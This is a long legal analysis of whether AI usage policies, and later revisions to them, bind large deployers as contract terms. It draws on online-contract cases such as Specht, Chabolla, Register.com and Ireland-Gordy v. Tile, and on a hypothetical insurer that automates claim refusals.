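# Enforcing changing AI usage policies against powerful deployers

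## What usage policies forbid and how they reach a deployer

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists the uses of an AI model that its developer forbids and the conditions the developer attaches to uses it considers risky. The developer is the company that makes the model and writes and publishes the policy. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or products, and it can be anything from a two-person start-up to a ministry of defence. Developers usually make the policy part of their customer contracts by referring to it there, and they revise it on their own, often while those contracts are still running.

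This causes little trouble with a small customer, because the developer can close the account and few small customers will hire a lawyer over it. A powerful deployer is one with the money, lawyers or legal authority to resist the developer's standard terms. It may have negotiated its own contract and built part of its business on the model, and it can refuse a new rule and wait to see what happens. Whether the policy, or next year's version of it, binds such a deployer is first a question of contract law.

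### The texts in force at the end of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, both put revised usage policies into effect in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". This includes people using its apps, businesses building on its programming interface, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and end users of other companies' products that include Claude. ConductAtlas, a service that archives online terms, dates the current version to 12 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, are much shorter. OpenAI makes compliance with them a condition of using its services, and a single set has covered all its products since October 2025.

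Developers apply their policies to a deployer's users through the deployer, because a declaration this broad does not bind anyone by itself. Someone who types a question into a bank's chatbot has made no agreement with Anthropic and may not know that the chatbot runs on Claude. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for business customers, the restrictions apply to both the customer and its users. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise when its users violate the policy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, required the customer only to make reasonable efforts to keep its users within the rules.

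Anthropic flatly forbids using its models to develop or design weapons, including software for targeting and fire control. It also forbids tracking people without their consent, which includes facial recognition and predictive policing. OpenAI bans weapons development, procurement and use, and bars national security, law enforcement and intelligence work unless it has reviewed and approved the use. However, Anthropic reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers", and OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions case by case.

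Other rules permit a use on conditions, and these matter more to most large companies. In insurance, for example, Anthropic classes underwriting, pricing, deciding claims and cancelling cover as high-risk. Before an insurer acts on the model's recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it, and the insurer must tell the individual concerned that AI played a part. Where the law allows, Anthropic exempts wholly favourable decisions from human review, so an insurer may pay a claim in full without review, but not in part. OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", names insurance among the areas, and has no matching exception for favourable decisions. An insurer that switched developers could therefore find that a process the old one allowed breaks the new one's rules. It is also unclear how closely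 a reviewer must read a recommendation for the review to be meaningful, which leaves a large deployer's lawyers plenty of room to argue.

Both companies warn in their policies that the text will change. Anthropic commits to updating its policy "as our technology and the associated risks evolve", and OpenAI writes, "We update as we learn". OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026, ten of them in the first two years. A change can also loosen the rules, as in November 2022, when OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications. Anthropic's previous revision, announced in *Usage policy update* (2025), took effect on 15 September 2025, about fourteen months before the current one. If both companies keep to roughly one revision a year, the policy will normally change during a two-year contract.

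It can also be hard to tell whether a revision has changed anything. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new text on training rival models as a clarification of existing restrictions, and uses the same word for its requirements on high-stakes uses. A customer that had read the old text as allowing more will see a new restriction. The update also lists approval requirements for "model-access intermediaries", platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A platform already in that business may well regard these as a new duty. OpenAI adds that existing agreements continue to apply, along with any express permissions in them, which may matter more to a customer with a negotiated contract than the rest of the update.

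### How a published policy becomes a contract term

A rule generally binds a customer only if it is part of a contract, so publishing it on a website is not enough. A contract requires assent and consideration. Assent means that each side shows, by words or conduct, that it agrees to the terms. Consideration is what each side gives or promises in exchange for what the other gives or promises. In an ordinary purchase of model access, the developer promises the service, and the deployer promises to pay and to keep within the restrictions. A party breaches the contract if it fails, without a legal excuse, to do what it promised.

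Lawyers sort online assent by what the customer actually does. With clickwrap, the customer accepts the terms by ticking a box or pressing a button that says so. Browsewrap is the name for terms that claim to bind anyone who uses a site or service, with no act of agreement at all. Developers' standard contracts try to have it both ways. Anthropic dates its agreement from the customer's first electronic consent or first use of the services, whichever comes earlier. OpenAI, in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, treated clicking "I agree", accepting an order form and using the services as equally good ways of agreeing. (OpenAI has since replaced that version; ConductAtlas records a successor dated 1 January 2026.)

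Anthropic lists more than a dozen legal documents on its website, but a business customer of either company deals mainly with four kinds:

- The main agreement covers payment, liability, termination and disputes. A small customer takes the developer's standard commercial terms, while a large one may negotiate its own version, often called a master agreement.
- The order form fixes the price, the quantity and the length of the deal, and in larger deals both sides sign it.
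- Product terms add rules for particular features, such as synthetic voices or software agents.
- The usage policy sets out the forbidden and restricted uses. Nobody signs it.

The unsigned usage policy becomes part of the contract through incorporation by reference, which means that the contract names a separate document and adopts it as part of its terms. Under Anthropic's current terms, customers and their users "may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms", and the same clause lists the Usage Policy among the documents "incorporated by reference into these Terms". A forbidden use is therefore meant to be a breach of the main agreement, just as non-payment would be. Similarly, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement "hereby incorporates by this reference the OpenAI Policies", a defined term that covers the usage policies and the product terms.

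Even after incorporation, some documents take priority over others. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement ranked them in case of conflict, putting the order form first, followed by the product terms, the agreement itself, and the policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), its current product terms, still prevail over the main agreement. Under the 2025 ranking, the policies contain most of the safety rules but yield to every other document, so a customer with enough bargaining power can override a prohibition by getting one sentence into its order form.

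A modification clause lets one party change a contract's terms later. Under Anthropic's clause, the company "may update these Terms at any time". An update takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it or the customer otherwise receives notice. Changes made in response to new law apply immediately, and no update applies retroactively. Any other amendment needs both parties' signatures, so only Anthropic can change the contract without the other party's agreement.

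In 2024, Anthropic's clause adopting the usage policy said that the policy "may be updated by Anthropic". The present clause lacks those words. Anthropic's power to revise the policy for an existing customer now seems to depend on the general modification clause, and on reading "these Terms" there to include the policy. That reading is probably right, since the same agreement elsewhere names the Usage Policy as part of the Terms, but a deployer with good lawyers could contest it.

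In May 2025, OpenAI claimed a comparable power to update both the agreement and the policies, and provided that a customer's continued use "constitutes acceptance of the update". But an update did not apply to order forms that both sides had signed before OpenAI notified the customer of it, unless the law required the change or the update concerned services launched later. OpenAI's contract for US government customers goes further and requires both sides to sign any material update to the agreement before it takes effect. The customers most able to resist a revision are therefore often already protected from it by their contracts.

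California law governs both developers' standard terms for customers outside Europe, and Irish law governs them for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A negotiated contract may specify a different law.

### Why safety is thought to rest on these policies

Developers also try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse certain requests and by running automated filters over inputs and outputs. Both methods work on text, and much misuse can't be detected from the text alone. A request to summarise a claims file and recommend payment or refusal looks the same whether an experienced adjuster will read the answer or a program will post the refusal letter unread. A request to match names to addresses looks the same whether it is for a charity's mailing list or a round of arrests. The difference between acceptable and forbidden use lies in what the deployer does afterwards,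 which the model can't see, and a promise from the deployer is one of the few ways to constrain it. A developer that discovers a new danger can also add a rule against it to its usage policy within days, long before it could retrain a model or a legislature could pass a statute, but that speed helps little if the new rule binds only new customers.

Developers count usage policies among their safeguards, with different degrees of confidence. Anthropic says its policy is meant to prevent uses that "create or contribute to real-world harm". Before it relaxes the policy for a government, it asks whether the "contractual use restrictions" and other safeguards are together adequate to mitigate those harms, so it is willing to rely partly on contract wording. OpenAI is more modest and calls its policies "just one way" of setting expectations within a broader system of protections. Outside the companies,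 Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley have argued that courts would decline to enforce many of these policies' restrictions.

Legislators have begun to rely on licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature postponed in 2025 from January to August 2026, requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden mark of origin in the images, video and audio their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require in the contract that the licensee preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The state has in effect handed part of the enforcement to the provider, which works only if the provider notices the change and is willing to cut off a paying customer.

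The EU's AI Act requires much less. Article 53 obliges providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, to draw up technical documentation that includes the model's acceptable use policies, and to pass those policies on to companies that build the model into their own systems. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with an exemption for many open-source models. The article does not prescribe what a policy must forbid or turn the policy into a contract. A regulator can use the article to find out what a developer has prohibited, but whether a deployer has to obey depends on the contract between the two companies and the national law that governs it.

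### An insurer halfway through its contract

Suppose an insurer signs a two-year contract with a developer on 1 January 2026 for $24 million, or $1 million a month. The contract adopts the developer's usage policy "as updated from time to time". The insurer uses the developer's model to read claims files and recommend payment or refusal, and for small claims its software carries out the recommendation without human review. The policy in force at signing does not forbid this.

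A new version of the policy takes effect in late November 2026 and requires a qualified person to review every refusal. The insurer has a little over thirteen months and about $13 million left on its contract. It carries on as before because it has moved the adjusters who could do the reviews to other work, its whole budget for the project assumed it would not need them, and its lawyers think the developer has no right to change the deal halfway through.

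What the developer can do about that depends on four questions. The first is whether the usage policy is part of the contract, since the insurer's officers signed a different document and may never have opened the policy. If it is, the second is whether the contract now includes the November version or still the version that existed on the day of signing. The third is whether a breach would lead to damages, a court order, the loss of access to the model, or nothing that would change the insurer's mind. The fourth is whether the developer can detect the breach, since the missing step is a person reading a file in the insurer's own office.

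## Whether the policy is part of the contract at all

The usage policy may bind the insurer even if none of its officers ever opened it, because a company can agree to a text without reading it. The developer has to prove that the insurer had notice of the policy and agreed to it, which it can do by showing that the insurer accepted the policy online or signed a contract that adopts it.

There is little case law on AI usage policies. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reported that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction for a breach of their terms. The rules on whether a policy is part of the contract come from disputes over browser software, tablets, gym classes and barge repairs, so lawyers on both sides would have to argue by analogy.

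### What counts as agreeing online

An online contract, like a paper one, requires notice of the terms and agreement to them. A customer who knew that terms applied had actual notice. A customer who did not know may still have had constructive notice, if a reasonable person using the site would have seen that there were terms. Ballon (2024), in *Mobile and Internet Contract Formation and Enforcement*, a treatise for practising lawyers, observes that customers seldom admit they knew, so most disputes are about constructive notice.

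California law, which the developers' standard terms usually adopt, has a two-part test for those disputes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set out and applied the test in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer must then do something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. A click counts only if the site has told the customer that clicking means agreeing. The company relying on the terms has the burden of proof.

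Clickwrap normally passes this test and browsewrap normally fails it. Most of the recent litigation concerns an intermediate form, the sign-in wrap, where the site links to its terms and tells customers that signing up or continuing will bind them, but doesn't make them open the link or tick a box.

The leading early case is *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corporation* (2002), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Netscape offered a free program, SmartDownload, that helped people download files. Several users sued, alleging that it secretly reported their downloads to Netscape, and Netscape tried to move the case to private arbitration under the program's licence. The users had clicked a "Download" button, but the only mention of the licence was further down the page, where they would have had to scroll to see it. Applying California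 law, the court held that the licence did not bind them. It reasoned that a reasonable person urged to download free software by clicking a button would have no reason to look for contract terms further down the page, and that clicking "Download" showed only that the users wanted the program.

A company may be unable to enforce its terms even if, unlike Netscape, it links to them in plain view. Kevin Nguyen bought two heavily discounted tablets from the bookseller Barnes & Noble in what vLex's *Ninth Circuit Refuses To Enforce Arbitration Clause Contained In 'Browsewrap' Agreement* describes as an online "fire sale". The company cancelled the order a day later because of high demand, and when Nguyen sued, it invoked an arbitration clause in its website's terms of use. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the clause. Every page of the site had a conspicuous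 link to the terms, close to the buttons that a buyer had to press, but nothing told buyers that using the site meant accepting them. The opinion, as quoted by Courthouse News, referred to courts' "traditional reluctance to enforce browsewrap agreements against individual consumers".

ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes, did tell its customers that they were agreeing to something, and it lost as well. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription in January 2020. The company paused its charges when the pandemic closed California's gyms and resumed them about a year later, and she sued under the state's consumer laws. The Ninth Circuit went through the sign-up pages one at a time to decide whether she had accepted the arbitration clause:

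- The first screen had suitable wording. It told customers that by clicking "Continue" they agreed to the terms. But the sentence was in the smallest type on the page, in grey, underneath a separate button for signing up with Facebook, where someone entering an email address had no reason to look.
- The second screen placed the notice better, but it read "By signing up you agree", and the only button was labelled "Continue". Nothing explained which step amounted to signing up.
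- The third screen had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button marked "Redeem now", with no indication that pressing the button meant agreeing.

ClassPass argued that anyone who had gone through all three screens must have understood. The majority replied that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one." Judge Bybee dissented, arguing that Chabolla had seen three adequate notices and clicked three times, and that the ruling would force internet companies to abandon designs the same court had previously approved.

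The law on sign-in wraps has not settled since. Two months later the Ninth Circuit ruled the same way in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, though Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* notes that one of the judges urged the court to reconsider its approach. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) contrasts both decisions with one from the Fourth Circuit. ClassPass did better in a later suit over credits that customers could not redeem, according to *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

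In May 2026 a ChatGPT user filed a class action accusing OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people type into the chatbot. OpenAI's terms require arbitration and rule out class actions, but they apply only if users accepted them. A line at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page says that users agree to the terms by messaging the chatbot. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* points out that users can send a message without ever looking at that line, which makes the notice hardly better than browsewrap. If a court agreed, OpenAI would also find it hard to show that those users had accepted its usage policies.

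### Why a large deployer gains little from the consumer cases

A company that spends millions on a model has usually signed an order form or clicked a button marked "I agree". Courts generally enforce such express agreements. Express agreement also saves the developer money, because proving implied agreement may require a trial, as Ballon explains. Even in *Specht*, the Second Circuit contrasted Netscape's users with a business that had accepted a software licence by clicking a box.

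The consumer rulings also depend on who the customer was and what they could expect. In *Chabolla* the Ninth Circuit asked whether the customer would have foreseen a continuing relationship with terms attached, and found the answer unclear for someone buying a discounted trial that ClassPass advertised with "no commitments". An insurer that commits $24 million over two years expects terms and employs people to read them. The *Specht* court similarly distinguished free downloads from paper contracts negotiated at arm's length. All three cases also concerned arbitration clauses. California courts are especially strict about requiring knowing consent when someone could lose the right to sue, and a ban on automated claims decisions takes away no comparable right.

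A business can bind itself to a service's terms without signing or clicking anything if it uses the service repeatedly and knows the terms. In the Second Circuit's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), Register.com sold internet domain names and had to let the public look up their owners' contact details. Verio, which sold web design and hosting, wrote a program that ran these searches many times a day and used the results to find customers. Each result came with a notice that by submitting the query the user agreed not to use the data for mass solicitation by email. Register.com later extended the ban to post and telephone. Verio stopped sending emails but kept sending letters and making calls. It argued that it had never agreed to the restrictions, because it had clicked nothing and the notice always arrived after the data.

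The judges thought this argument might well have succeeded if Verio had made only one query or a few. They explained why it failed with the example of a visitor to a roadside fruit stand who bites into an apple and sees a sign pricing apples at 50 cents only when turning to leave. The visitor may owe nothing for that first apple. But someone who knows about the sign, comes back every day and keeps eating apples without paying has no such excuse. Verio admitted that it knew Register.com's conditions, and the court held that someone who takes a benefit knowing the terms on which it is offered accepts those terms, whether or not they say "I agree". Verio also claimed to have rejected the terms, but the court answered that Verio could either take the data on those terms or leave it alone.

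This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that Register.com was likely to win. A third judge, Fred Parker, died before the decision. In a draft opinion, which the court published as an appendix, he doubted that the two companies had formed a contract.

A deployer's software may call a developer's model thousands of times an hour, and its lawyers have very likely exchanged emails with the developer about the usage policy. Those emails would prove actual notice even if the lawyers objected to the policy in them. Unlike Verio, which was taking data it had not paid for, the insurer has already bought two years of access. Its continued use is therefore good evidence that it accepted the policy in force when it signed, but much weaker evidence that it accepted a later one.

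### How a signed contract brings in an unsigned policy

A large deployer will therefore rarely dispute that a contract exists. The insurer wants its contract, which entitles it to the model at an agreed price, and disputes only whether the usage policy is part of that contract. The answer depends on whether the contract incorporates the policy by reference.

The Ninth Circuit (2015) summarised California's test for making another document part of a contract in a case where a bank wanted three separate documents read as one agreement. The contract must refer to the other document clearly and unequivocally. The party relying on that document must call the reference to the other side's attention, and the other side must consent. Both parties must also know the document's terms or be able to get hold of them easily. Courts elsewhere use similar tests, and none of the tests requires anyone to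 have read the document.

The Fifth Circuit's *One Beacon Insurance Company v. Crowley Marine Services, Inc* (2011) shows how far incorporation by reference can go between businesses. In March 2007 Crowley, a tug and barge owner, hired a repair yard called Tubal-Cain to work on one of its barges. They agreed the job orally, and Crowley then issued a repair order that neither side signed. A notice in capital letters on the first page said that Crowley issued the order in accordance with the purchase order terms and conditions on "www.crowley.com / documents & forms". That was not a working web address. To find the terms, a reader had to open Crowley's home page, click on "Documents & Forms", pick "Vendor Relations" from a menu and then select the terms, which appeared in roughly four-point type.

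Those terms obliged the yard to take out insurance covering Crowley and to compensate it for injury claims, even where Crowley's own negligence was the sole cause. When an electrician working for a subcontractor reported a severe shock and a fall on the barge and sued both companies, Crowley demanded that Tubal-Cain pay. The yard's president, Eddie Van Huis, testified that he had received the order and understood the notice but had never visited the website, because he thought the orders only confirmed what the companies had already agreed.

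The court, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held Tubal-Cain to the terms. The order plainly adopted them and identified where they were, and a reasonable person could have found them. Tubal-Cain had received the same notice on eight earlier jobs within about a year and had never objected. The judges also gave weight to the finding that both sides were commercial companies with procedures for reviewing contracts. Van Huis normally reviewed contracts with an accountant and a lawyer, and skipping this step for Crowley's orders did not help him. The case fell under maritime law, but the court relied on general principles of contract, so other courts could follow its reasoning in a dispute about software.

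In *Orduna S.A. v. Zen-Noh Grain Corp* (1990), the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a clause incorporated by reference between businesses. A shipowner's agent had signed an application for a berth at Zen-Noh's grain terminal, certifying that the shipowner was subject to "all applicable tariffs, rules, and regulations" of Zen-Noh and two other bodies, and that it had received and read copies. After an accident with a grain elevator damaged the ship, Zen-Noh relied on a clause in one of its dock tariffs that shifted liability for its own negligence to the shipowner. As the Fifth Circuit later explained in *One Beacon*, the application neither listed the documents nor identified the tariff by date or number, and the shipowner had never received a copy. The shipowner did not have to honour the clause, despite the signed statement.

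Courts demand special clarity before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so a reference as vague as Zen-Noh's might still have brought in a more ordinary term. The contrast between the cases is still useful for drafting AI contracts. A clause that adopts "the Usage Policy" and links to a single public page, as the insurer's contract does, is at least as clear as Crowley's notice. A clause that requires the customer to follow "all applicable policies and guidelines" of the developer is much closer to Zen-Noh's, particularly if the developer later relies on a page the customer had no reason to know about.

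### Objections that AI contracts invite

In a large company, the person who accepts the online terms is often an engineer. Suppose a data scientist at the insurer opens an account with a company card to try the model on old claims files, and clicks "I agree". An employee can bind an employer with actual authority, which means the employer has given the employee the power to make such contracts, either expressly or as part of the job. Apparent authority is also enough, and it exists where the employer's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the employee has that power, as when a company gives someone the title of head of procurement. The employee's own assurance does not create apparent authority, so a sentence in the online terms in which the person clicking declares a right to bind the company proves little. The data scientist may well lack both kinds of authority for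 a contract that restricts how the whole company handles claims.

This objection gets weaker the longer the account stays open. A company that learns of an unauthorised contract and keeps the benefits ratifies it, or adopts it as its own. A provision of California's Civil Code, which the Second Circuit quoted in *Specht*, treats voluntary acceptance of a transaction's benefit as consent to its obligations, so far as the person accepting knows or ought to know the facts. An insurer that has paid the developer's invoices for a year will struggle to argue that its employee's click did not bind it. Its argument would be stronger if the account were a few weeks old, or if the employee had paid for it personally and no manager knew. But if the insurer won, it would have no contract and so no right to the service, and the developer could close the account. The objection matters mainly for trial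 accounts that grow into real projects, because officers with authority sign the large deals. Governments are harder to bind, since an official's apparent authority does not bind the United States.

A link to a page that changes raises a different problem. In *One Beacon*, the Fifth Circuit noted that Crowley's terms had not changed in wording or location on the website throughout the companies' dealings. Usage policies are less stable. The court also mentioned *Trujillo v. Apple*, a consumer case in which an arbitration clause failed partly because the copy of the terms on the company's website was out of date.

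A contract that links to a changing page can still incorporate the version that was online on the day of signing, because anyone who followed the link that day could have read it. The developer then has to prove which version that was. Ballon stresses the importance of keeping evidence of what online terms contained, because companies revise them so often, and independent archives such as ConductAtlas make this easier to prove. A developer that merges its policies, as OpenAI did in 2025, gives the deployer another possible argument, because an older contract may name a document that no longer exists in that form. Whether the contract also incorporates versions written after signing is a harder question, and the words "as updated from time to time" may not be enough to include them.

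Policies also refer to other policies. A master agreement might adopt a usage policy that refers to a page on high-risk uses, which in turn relies on a help article explaining what human review involves. Each reference has to be clear enough by itself. The first usually will be, but a loose mention of "our guidelines" two documents removed from the master agreement is open to the objection that defeated Zen-Noh. This could decide the insurer's case if only the help article required a person to review every refusal.

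Agreement to one product's terms may not cover another product either. Before installing Netscape's browser, the users in *Specht* had clicked "Yes" to the browser's licence, and Netscape argued that this licence also covered their complaint about SmartDownload. The Second Circuit disagreed because the licence named only browser programs and had a clause making it the entire agreement on its subject. A deployer whose contract covers a text model and has a similar clause could cite this ruling if the developer tried to hold it to separate terms for software agents.

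Developers are in the weakest position when a company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, because there may be no account, order form or click to accept terms. The nearest precedent is again *Specht*. One of the users, Michael Fagan, testified that he had got SmartDownload from ZDNet, a site with no connection to Netscape. ZDNet's pages did not mention the licence and offered only a link to "more information". The Second Circuit held that the licence did not bind him either. An engineer who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a website the developer doesn't run is in much the same position.

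A large company is more likely than Fagan to know about the licence, since weights usually come with a licence file and corporate lawyers often check it before anyone builds on the model. If the company knew the conditions before it downloaded the files, the Second Circuit's reasoning in *Register.com* would treat the download as acceptance. If it found the licence only afterwards, it resembles the visitor who has already bitten into the first apple, and it never needs to download the files again. The developer could cite older cases about boxed software, in which courts held buyers to a printed licence because they had a chance to read it and kept the product. But those buyers could return the software for a refund, while a company that downloaded a model for free has nothing to return.

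Sometimes a program fetches the files automatically and no person sees the licence. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that when a bot copies a website, including terms that forbid the copying, the company that deployed the bot has actual notice of those terms. Atkinson makes this new argument about AI developers that collect training data from other people's sites, but it would apply equally well to a deployer whose software downloads a licence file along with the weights.

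Even then, the licence would bind only the company that accepted it. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of service bind, at most, those who deal with the developer. A deployer that received the weights from a contractor could argue that it had no agreement with the developer. The developer would then have to rely on copyright in the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt exists.

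## When a revised policy binds the deployer

One party to a contract cannot change it alone, so a stricter usage policy that a developer publishes halfway through a deployer's contract is legally only an offer to amend. It binds the deployer if the deployer accepts it or agreed in advance to accept later versions. The insurer's contract adopts the policy "as updated from time to time", so the developer will argue that the insurer agreed in advance. Courts accept such agreements, but they usually also want to see that the customer had notice of the change and time to respond, and then did something that showed acceptance.

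In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2007, a customer's continued use of a service did not count as acceptance of revised terms because he did not know about them. Joe Douglas had a contract for long-distance telephone service, which Talk America took over. Talk America added service charges and an arbitration clause, and posted the revised contract on its website without otherwise notifying him. Douglas used the service for four years and never visited the site. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Amending Terms of Service* (2007), the court held that parties have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis", and thought that even if Douglas had visited the site, he would have had no reason to look at the contract again.

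### Consent given in advance

A customer who accepts a modification clause agrees in advance to changes the other side will write later. Vedder Price's *Have a Website* says one-sided changes to online contracts are generally permitted, but that courts ask whether the user had reasonable notice and an opportunity to review them. It cites a model statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which validates a good-faith change if the party making it "reasonably notifies the other party". Only Virginia and Maryland enacted that statute, so courts elsewhere apply ordinary contract law.

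Courts disagree about whether a clause can remove the need for notice. A federal court in Illinois held that it can. A customer's 2014 contract let the photo-printing company Shutterfly change its terms at any time just by posting new ones on its website. Shutterfly did so in May 2015, and the customer kept using its products. Carlton Fields' *Illinois Federal Court Finds Shutterfly User Must Arbitrate Illinois Biometric Privacy Claim* reports that the court rejected her complaint about lack of notice and held her to the 2015 terms.

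The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *Stover v. Experian* (2020). Stover signed up for a credit-score service in 2014, under terms that treated any later use of the website as acceptance of changed terms, and cancelled the same year. She next visited the site briefly in 2018, just before she sued. According to the law firm Severson & Werson's summary of the decision, the 2018 terms did not become part of her contract, because she did not claim to have seen or agreed to them.

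In March 2026 a federal court in Colorado reached both results in a single ruling, *Pierce v. Photobucket*. Photobucket stores photographs online, and most of its users had left years earlier without removing theirs. In 2024 it emailed them new terms, which allowed it to extract biometric data from the photographs for AI purposes unless users opted out within 45 days. The new terms also included an arbitration clause. Pierce had not logged in since 2014, and his old terms treated "continued use" as acceptance of changes. The court held that leaving photographs on a server is not continued use.

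The court held Niki Hughes to the new terms, even though she had last logged in no later than 2011. Her 2006 terms had advised users to check the website for changes, and she had not opted out. *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, on Eric Goldman's blog, finds no convincing difference between her and Pierce, since his terms also told him to review them regularly. The cases do differ in that Hughes admitted receiving the emails, and California law governed her contract while Colorado law governed his. Even so, a duty to keep checking a website for thirteen years is very hard to reconcile with *Douglas*.

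In a court that follows *Douglas* and *Stover*, a deployer can argue that a new version of the policy on the developer's website does not bind it until the deployer has notice. It can't argue that its account was idle if its software calls a model all day.

### Whether an email is enough

Developers can avoid most of this trouble by writing to customers when a policy changes. Anthropic says it will email customers when it updates its usage policy or commercial terms. In most of the recent cases, however, the recipients apparently never read the emails.

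In *Sifuentes v. Dropbox, Inc* (2022), the federal trial court for the Northern District of California refused to enforce an arbitration clause that Dropbox, the file-storage company, had announced to users by email in 2014. The email included a plain-language summary and links to the new terms and an opt-out form. The court found no evidence that the user had opened the email, that Dropbox had tracked whether he did, or that he had to agree before he could go on using the service, as quoted in National Law Review's *Bombshell Ruling Puts Amendments to Click-Wrap and Terms of Use Agreements*.

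The dating app Bumble had also emailed its users, but *Amending Your TOS*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court gave the email little weight. Bumble won because it had shown users a "blocker card", a screen they had to click through to continue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time to Rethink Amending Online Agreements* (2022) concluded that the courts were setting a high standard that most online services did not then meet.

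In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit seemed to make it easier to bind users to revised terms. *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026) concerned small tracking devices that, according to the plaintiffs, stalkers had used to follow them. Two of the plaintiffs, Melissa Broad and a woman suing as Jane Doe, had accepted earlier versions of Tile's terms. In October 2023 Tile emailed all account holders a link to the new text under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy". Tile wrote that anyone who used its apps on or after 26 November would be agreeing to it. Broad found the email in her spam folder the following January, and Doe never knew Tile had sent it. Both opened the app in 2024, Doe to search for her alleged stalker's tracker.

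The court held that both women had accepted the new terms. It weighed three factors in deciding whether they had enough notice:

- The context favoured Tile, because people who register an email address with a service should expect updates there while the account is active.
- The design of the email favoured Tile too. It was legible, the subject line announced new terms and the link was easy to see. The email did not mention the changes to the arbitration clause, but the court held that a notice need not discuss every revision.
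- The absence of any other notice counted against Tile, which could have shown users a pop-up the next time they opened the app.

Opening the app after such a notice counted as acceptance, whatever the two women privately intended. In the earlier terms, Tile had promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section "unless you expressly agree to them". The court found that using the app met even this condition, because the email had defined use as agreement.

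*Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the court for not considering what Tile's earlier terms provided about amendments in general. Those terms would have affected what a reasonable customer expected to find in an email. The post also asks whether customers now have notice of everything in their spam folders. The judges said they were not approving notice by mass email in every case.

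Five months later, the same court ruled against a company that had relied on email. Scott Rickes sued his former employer, Thermo Fisher Scientific, for age discrimination, and the company invoked an arbitration agreement it had distributed to staff in 2019. It had given employees 45 days to opt out and sent four emails about the agreement to his work address. Its records did not show that he had opened any of them or clicked the link, and he testified that he received a lot of work email and had never seen the agreement. In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that silence followed by continued employment was not acceptance.

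These two decisions are hard to reconcile because Doe had not seen Tile's email, just as Rickes had not seen Thermo Fisher's. The best distinction is that Doe was already a customer under Tile's terms and then did something the email had defined as acceptance, while Rickes only kept doing his job. Neither decision is binding precedent, but in *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) expect lawyers to cite *Rickes* against any company that relies on emailed notices.

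The most useful passage in *Rickes* for the insurer's developer is the one distinguishing *Gupta v. Morgan Stanley*, a 2019 decision for the employer by the federal appeals court in Chicago. The Ninth Circuit distinguished it partly because the employee in *Gupta* had signed a contract authorising the employer to modify its dispute procedures later. The insurer's officers likewise signed a contract that refers to later updates. Its lawyers have also read the new rule, since they have already concluded that the developer had no right to impose it, so the insurer can't point to an unopened email and claim it didn't know about the rule.

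However, reading a new policy doesn't count as accepting it. The streaming service HBO Max emailed subscribers that continuing to subscribe or watch would mean they agreed to its updated terms, and some of them clicked the link to read the changes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Users Bound by Updated Arbitration Agreements* reports that a federal court in New York refused to treat that click as assent, because users must be able to review terms before they agree to them. The insurer's lawyers can therefore study a new policy without accepting it, though they can't later deny that they had notice.

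### A changing document between two businesses

Nearly all of these cases involve consumers or employees. The Northern District of Ohio's *Discount Drug Mart, Inc. v. Devos, LTD* (2013) is closer to the insurer's situation, because both parties were companies and the disputed terms were on a website that one of them could change. Ohio-based Discount Drug Mart hired a New York company, Guaranteed Returns, in 2009 to process expired and recalled medicines and pass on the credits due for them. It later sued in Ohio, alleging that Guaranteed Returns had kept some of the money. Guaranteed Returns argued that its standard terms allowed lawsuits only in two New York counties.

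The signed agreement was "subject to" those standard terms and gave the web address and tab where they appeared. The judge accepted that the reference was clear. But under the test she applied, incorporating the terms must also not cause "surprise or hardship", and she found that it could, because Guaranteed Returns was free to change them whenever it liked and admitted having done so. There was also no evidence that the clause about New York courts had been on the website when the parties signed. She held that the website terms were not part of the contract.

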